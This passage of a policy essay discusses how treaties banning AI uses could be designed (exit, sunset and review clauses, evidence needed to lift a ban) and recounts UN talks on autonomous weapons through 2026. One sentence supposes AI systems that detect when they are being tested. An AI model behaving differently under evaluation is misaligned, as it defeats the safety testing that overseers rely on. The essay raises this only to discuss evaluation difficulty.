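Under the exit clause, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out must also stay in the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine therefore had no lawful way to leave, so it declared that it had "suspended" the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. The clause gives a country that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A similar clause in an AI treaty could lead governments to withdraw at the first sign of a crisis.

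It is too early to say how much harm the withdrawals will do. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But the first withdrawals took effect only in the last days of that year, so they cannot explain the increase. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

#### Mining in Antarctica

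States came closest to a permanent ban in Antarctica. In 1991 they agreed on a protocol that forbids all mining there except for scientific research. The ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until that year, lifting it requires all the states that govern Antarctica to agree. From then on, any one of them can demand a conference to review the ban, but lifting it will still require approval from three-quarters of them, including every state that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules for mining must already be in force.

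Even this protocol lets any party leave, with two years' notice, if the review conference agrees to change the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years. Governments that might one day want Antarctic minerals could therefore sign without permanently giving up the option to mine them.

Nobody has mined in Antarctica since the Madrid Protocol banned it, but this is weak evidence that permanent bans work. Drilling through deep ice far from any port would lose money at today's prices, so the ban has cost its members almost nothing. A ban on profitable AI would come under pressure from the start. The protocol is a better precedent for banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, where governments also have little to gain by leaving.

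### Designs between permanent and temporary

States can agree to a ban that is open to change without letting any one party drop it at will. They first need to decide whether the ban ends or continues if they later disagree. Under a sunset clause, a ban ends unless states renew it, while under a review clause, it continues unless they change it. If the parties decide by consensus, a single state could end a ban with a sunset clause by refusing to renew it, or keep a ban with a review clause in place by refusing to change it. A ban meant to prevent irreversible harm should continue by default.

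As a compromise, states that are nervous about a permanent ban could follow the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by adopting a ban for a fixed term, then holding a conference to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Under that treaty, a majority of the parties could make the decision, so no single state could end the treaty. A majority might still let an AI ban lapse, and companies could spend the fixed term preparing for that.

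#### Easier to tighten than to relax

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how to strengthen a ban quickly. Its parties can change the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They have to seek consensus first, but if they can't reach it, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can bind all of them. In 1987 the parties planned only to halve their use of the main group of chemicals. By 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would end almost all use by 1996.

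An AI treaty could use a procedure like this to tighten its annexes and require a larger majority to relax them. The value-of-waiting example supports this difference, because keeping a ban on a safe use for another period causes a loss of 100, while lifting a ban on a dangerous use causes a loss of 1,400. Governments may dislike being outvoted on a technology they consider vital, so they would probably want a right to leave in return. That would be a reasonable concession for a ban that can keep up with the technology.

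#### Release on agreed evidence

Some of the best-known proposals for strict bans on AI are conditional. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The law firm DDG calls this a suspension of development. Campaigners who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone have published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

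The example shows roughly how strong the evidence should be. Lifting the ban for one period is worth 100 − 1,500*p*, where *p* is the chance that the use is still dangerous. Governments should lift it only if they are more than about 93 per cent sure that the use is safe. With a loss of 15,000, they should be more than 99.3 per cent sure. Such confidence would be very hard to reach for systems that may detect when they are being tested.

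"Broad scientific consensus" is too vague for a treaty, because governments would argue about which scientists count and how many may dissent. States could instead agree in advance on the tests a system has to pass and on who runs them. The UN's Scientific Panel could report on whether the evidence meets that standard, and governments would then vote on whether to lift the ban.

The condition for lifting a ban also has to be one that research can meet. If nobody knows how to show that a system is controllable, and the ban forbids the experiments that might show it, the ban becomes permanent in practice. States could allow such experiments in a few closely inspected laboratories. If the experiments would be too dangerous even there, states should say that the ban may last indefinitely, so that each country knows what it is giving up before it signs.

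## What do the talks on autonomous weapons show?

UN members have spent longer trying to agree on a red line for autonomous weapons than for any other use of AI. Since 2013 they have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one state can block a decision. Most governments now want a treaty and have a fairly clear idea of what it should contain. But in November 2026, states failed to agree to negotiate one.

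The consensus rule let a few governments block the rest, but it does not explain why they wanted to. Russia and the United States expect autonomous weapons to be useful in war, and a different voting rule would not change that. It would, however, let the other states write a treaty without them, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

### Thirteen years of talks

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked every country to halt work on weapons that could choose their own targets. That November the CCW's members agreed to hold a meeting on the subject. After three years of informal meetings they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members. It had to cancel its first session in 2017 because too many states had not paid their dues.

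The group's best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law that limits how armies may fight) applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check that a new weapon is lawful. Another principle is that the technology should not be described as if it were a person. States already had most of these duties, so endorsing the list required them to change little.

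At the December 2021 review conference, most members wanted to negotiate a treaty, but Russia, the United States and India were among those opposed. In 2023 the members agreed that the experts would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open the main question of whether the result would be binding.

The experts agreed on those elements in September 2026, and *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (Diemer, 2026) reported the agreement as a first success. But American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

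In July 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations, a far easier target that states also missed.

### What the General Assembly votes measure

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the vote counts from its First Committee, where all 193 members can vote before the full Assembly does.

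| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument under the CCW |

Support has barely changed since 2023, even though the requests have become stronger. The United States, however, voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined it in voting against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

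The 163 governments voted for a resolution that calls for "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so they do not necessarily all want a binding treaty. Some of them have promised very little. Campaigners count fewer supporters of a treaty, with Løvold giving 130 countries and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counting 98 at the November conference. That is still a large majority of the states that took a position.

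### Ban some systems, restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control or use lawfully, and to restrict all others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, set out a detailed version of this proposal in 2021. The table applies the ICRC's approach to four examples.

| System | Treatment under the ICRC's approach |
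|---|---|
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed, with a crew who can switch it off |
| A drone that searches a small area for tanks for 20 minutes | Allowed, with limits on area, time and targets |
| A drone that keeps changing how it picks targets after launch, so that nobody can predict what it will attack | Banned |
| A drone that selects people to kill | Banned |

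The last row is the most disputed. Guterres's 2023 wording would ban only systems that lack human control and cannot comply with the law. An army could argue that this ban would not cover a drone hunting soldiers along a trench with no civilians for miles. A good reply is that it is illegal to attack soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded, and software may not recognise either.

### What would "meaningful human control" require?

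The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and states still have not agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require a person who understands how the weapon will behave and knows enough about the place to judge whether an attack would be lawful. That person must also limit where, when and against what the weapon operates, be able to stop it where possible, and be accountable for the result.

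A human who approves each shot does not necessarily have this kind of control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Its operators had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had very little time to question the classification and hardly any basis for rejecting it.

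Limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates can matter more than whether a person presses a button. In a hypothetical example, a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. One commander sends the drone over a single stretch of road for 20 minutes, when about 10 civilian vehicles will pass. The chance of a wrongful attack is about 1 per cent. Another commander sends a fleet of the same drones over a whole district for a day, where they see 20,000 civilian vehicles, and should expect about 20 wrongful attacks. If the software were ten times as accurate, there would still be about two.

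The American military prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has been in its own policy since 2012, before the UN talks began, so the wording did not come from the talks. Under this wording, it can be enough for a commander to exercise judgment once, when launching the weapon. Most supporters of meaningful human control also accept that nobody will approve every target, so the two sides are closer than their preferred phrases make them seem. They still disagree about how tightly a treaty should limit what happens after launch.

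### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, after which the experts would submit a draft protocol. A protocol is an addition to the CCW that binds the states that accept it. The CCW has five, including one on blinding lasers. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028.

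Russia first wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted any member to be able to stop them if they became "politicised". The European Union, which attends as an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November ended without adopting their agendas. The United States objected to Russia's conditions, so the two powers were not working together on everything. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

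At the conference, a clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. At the midpoint, the campaign published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up about 77 per cent of its 128 members, which would be enough to win a two-thirds vote if the CCW took such votes, but it does not.

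The wording became steadily weaker over the last two days of the talks. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
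| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Still in dispute | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to become one, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

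Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, but the specific objections he describes from the last night are Russian. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed. Other reports support the broad outline of his account. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo summary that also names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate.

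The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the change from "protocol" to "instrument". In 2019, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, a project Russia had sponsored, and the committee produced a binding treaty. States knew from the start that they were writing a convention, whereas the CCW's experts have until 2028 to draft a text without knowing whether it will be binding. They will then recommend a legal form, which again requires consensus.

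### Is existing law enough?

Jurist reports that Russia contends international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. This argument is better than Russia's procedural tactics might suggest. The law bars commanders from targeting civilians, causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, or using a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military target. A drone that attacks unpredictably is therefore probably already unlawful. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Any treaty that armies are supposed to obey will have to do this.

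But the existing rules do not specify how long a drone may search on its own or how much its commander must know about the area. Two armies could apply the same rule to the drone over the district and reach opposite conclusions. Most governments at the conference therefore held that the law was not designed for automated targeting. A protocol could add these details without replacing the law that Russia wants to keep.

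The United States favours voluntary norms. States can write these faster than treaties and revise them as the technology changes, and the armies that have the weapons may be more willing to accept them. The poor record of security treaties in Hoffman and colleagues' review gives this view some support. However, the UN's voluntary cyber norms have worked least well at restraining states, and restraint matters most here. Trump's agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions, announced on the day the Geneva draft filled up with alternative wordings, suggests that the United States objects less to the principle than to a binding treaty.

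Supporters of binding rules argue that time is short. In August the UN and the Red Cross appealed for urgent rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to these weapons. According to ABC News, activists say drones that strike on their own have been used in a few places but are not yet widespread.

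The war in Ukraine supports the case for reaching an agreement quickly, though it also makes agreement harder. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack without the link has an advantage. An army that depends on autonomous drones is much less likely to give them up than armies were to give up blinding lasers, and each year of talks gives more armies time to become dependent on them.

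The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had ruled out a treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The Swiss were judging their own work, but they have a point, because the experts previously had to list the elements of an instrument and now have to write one by a fixed date. Negotiators also told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal showed the UN's disarmament process could still function. Still, "significant" is too generous, because Russia can repeat its 2026 objections in 2028.

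### Could the General Assembly take over?

The General Assembly could launch its own negotiations by a vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at the end of a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It entered into force in 2014. Russia has never joined and the United States signed but did not ratify, though China joined in 2020.

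Negotiations under the UN General Assembly would include all 193 UN members, 65 more than the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has. They could also cover police and border forces, which mostly operate outside armed conflict and therefore outside the CCW. But the Assembly cannot make a state join a treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

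It is also unclear how many of the 163 governments would support launching talks outside the CCW, since the resolution they backed asks the CCW to negotiate. Some may have voted for it because the military powers belong to the CCW. The Assembly would find out only by voting on a resolution to launch talks elsewhere.

### A treaty among the willing

Løvold reports that before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, called for a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions. Work on both treaties began after the CCW had disappointed the states that wanted a ban.

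In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited other governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, and 122 did so that December. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the text when it asked for exceptions. Norway likewise invited governments to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on them in 2006. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode at first and kill people later. States adopted the treaty banning them in May 2008.

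The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine ban nor the ban on cluster munitions. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made mines have stopped. Some would have stopped anyway, but the treaty requires members to destroy their stocks, so it accounts for at least part of the change. The bans also had some effect in countries that did not join. In 2016, after political opposition had made exports difficult, Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would end production.

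The treaties protected people much less when large armies went to war. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Some of Russia's neighbours have also left the landmine ban.

| Route | Who can stop it | What supporters gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Any member | The main military powers take part | Probably a weak text, or none |
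| General Assembly | Enough states voting against | Universal membership and UN procedures | The military powers can stay out |
| Treaty among the willing | No outside state | Speed and stricter rules | The same powers stay out, and fewer states may join at first |

A treaty joined only by willing states would be harder to verify for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may be able to attack without it after a software update. The treaty would also do little to protect soldiers and civilians in a war between non-members.

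A treaty could still be worth having. Most countries will buy autonomous weapons rather than develop them, and members could refuse to buy or sell the banned kinds and stop their companies from supplying parts. The best time to start preparing is now, because the states that want a treaty can write their preferred text while the CCW works on its own version. If Russia blocks the CCW's version in 2028, they could take a finished draft to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did.

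Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should also not accept a weak agreement just to keep the great powers involved. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the existing treaty and would have permitted many newer types. About 50 states thought it would undermine that treaty, and the consensus rule let them block it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons will be able to block a weak agreement in the same way in 2028.

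### What carries over to civilian AI?

The first lesson is that the chairs should settle the agenda and speaking order before governments meet in New York in May 2027, where they are supposed to agree on common understandings. Otherwise, one unhappy delegation could use up much of the two days disputing who may speak. The chairs should also tell governments in advance what will happen if they cannot all agree. For example, the chairs could publish the majority's text with the objections of named governments attached. Dissenters would then have to explain themselves publicly, and the others would still have a text to use.

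American opposition also extends beyond autonomous weapons. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in a Security Council debate on AI and peace and security (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Keeping military uses out of the Global Dialogue may have avoided some arguments, but it did not remove this objection, because Kratsios rejected international control of AI in general.

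The work on human control is useful beyond weapons. Guterres has said that humans must decide in justice, health care and policing. A nurse who has to approve 400 automated recommendations in a shift is in much the same position as the Patriot operators. A hospital could limit what the system may do on its own, how many decisions it sends to one person and how long it runs before someone reviews the results. Companies could apply similar limits to AI agents through permissions and spending caps.

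The politics of autonomous weapons differ from those of civilian AI. In the CCW, the governments that can veto a treaty are the ones whose armies it would restrict. Rules on civilian AI mostly restrict companies, and a government may want its companies' AI to be safe even if it refuses to restrict its army. Countries that buy civilian AI can also set conditions for its sellers, but they have no such power over an enemy's weapons.

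A treaty joined only by willing states would therefore work better for rules on civilian products, such as shared tests for medical software, than for weapons. But buyers can do little to enforce limits on how companies develop frontier models, so the absence of the great powers would weaken a treaty on those limits even more than it weakened the landmine treaty.
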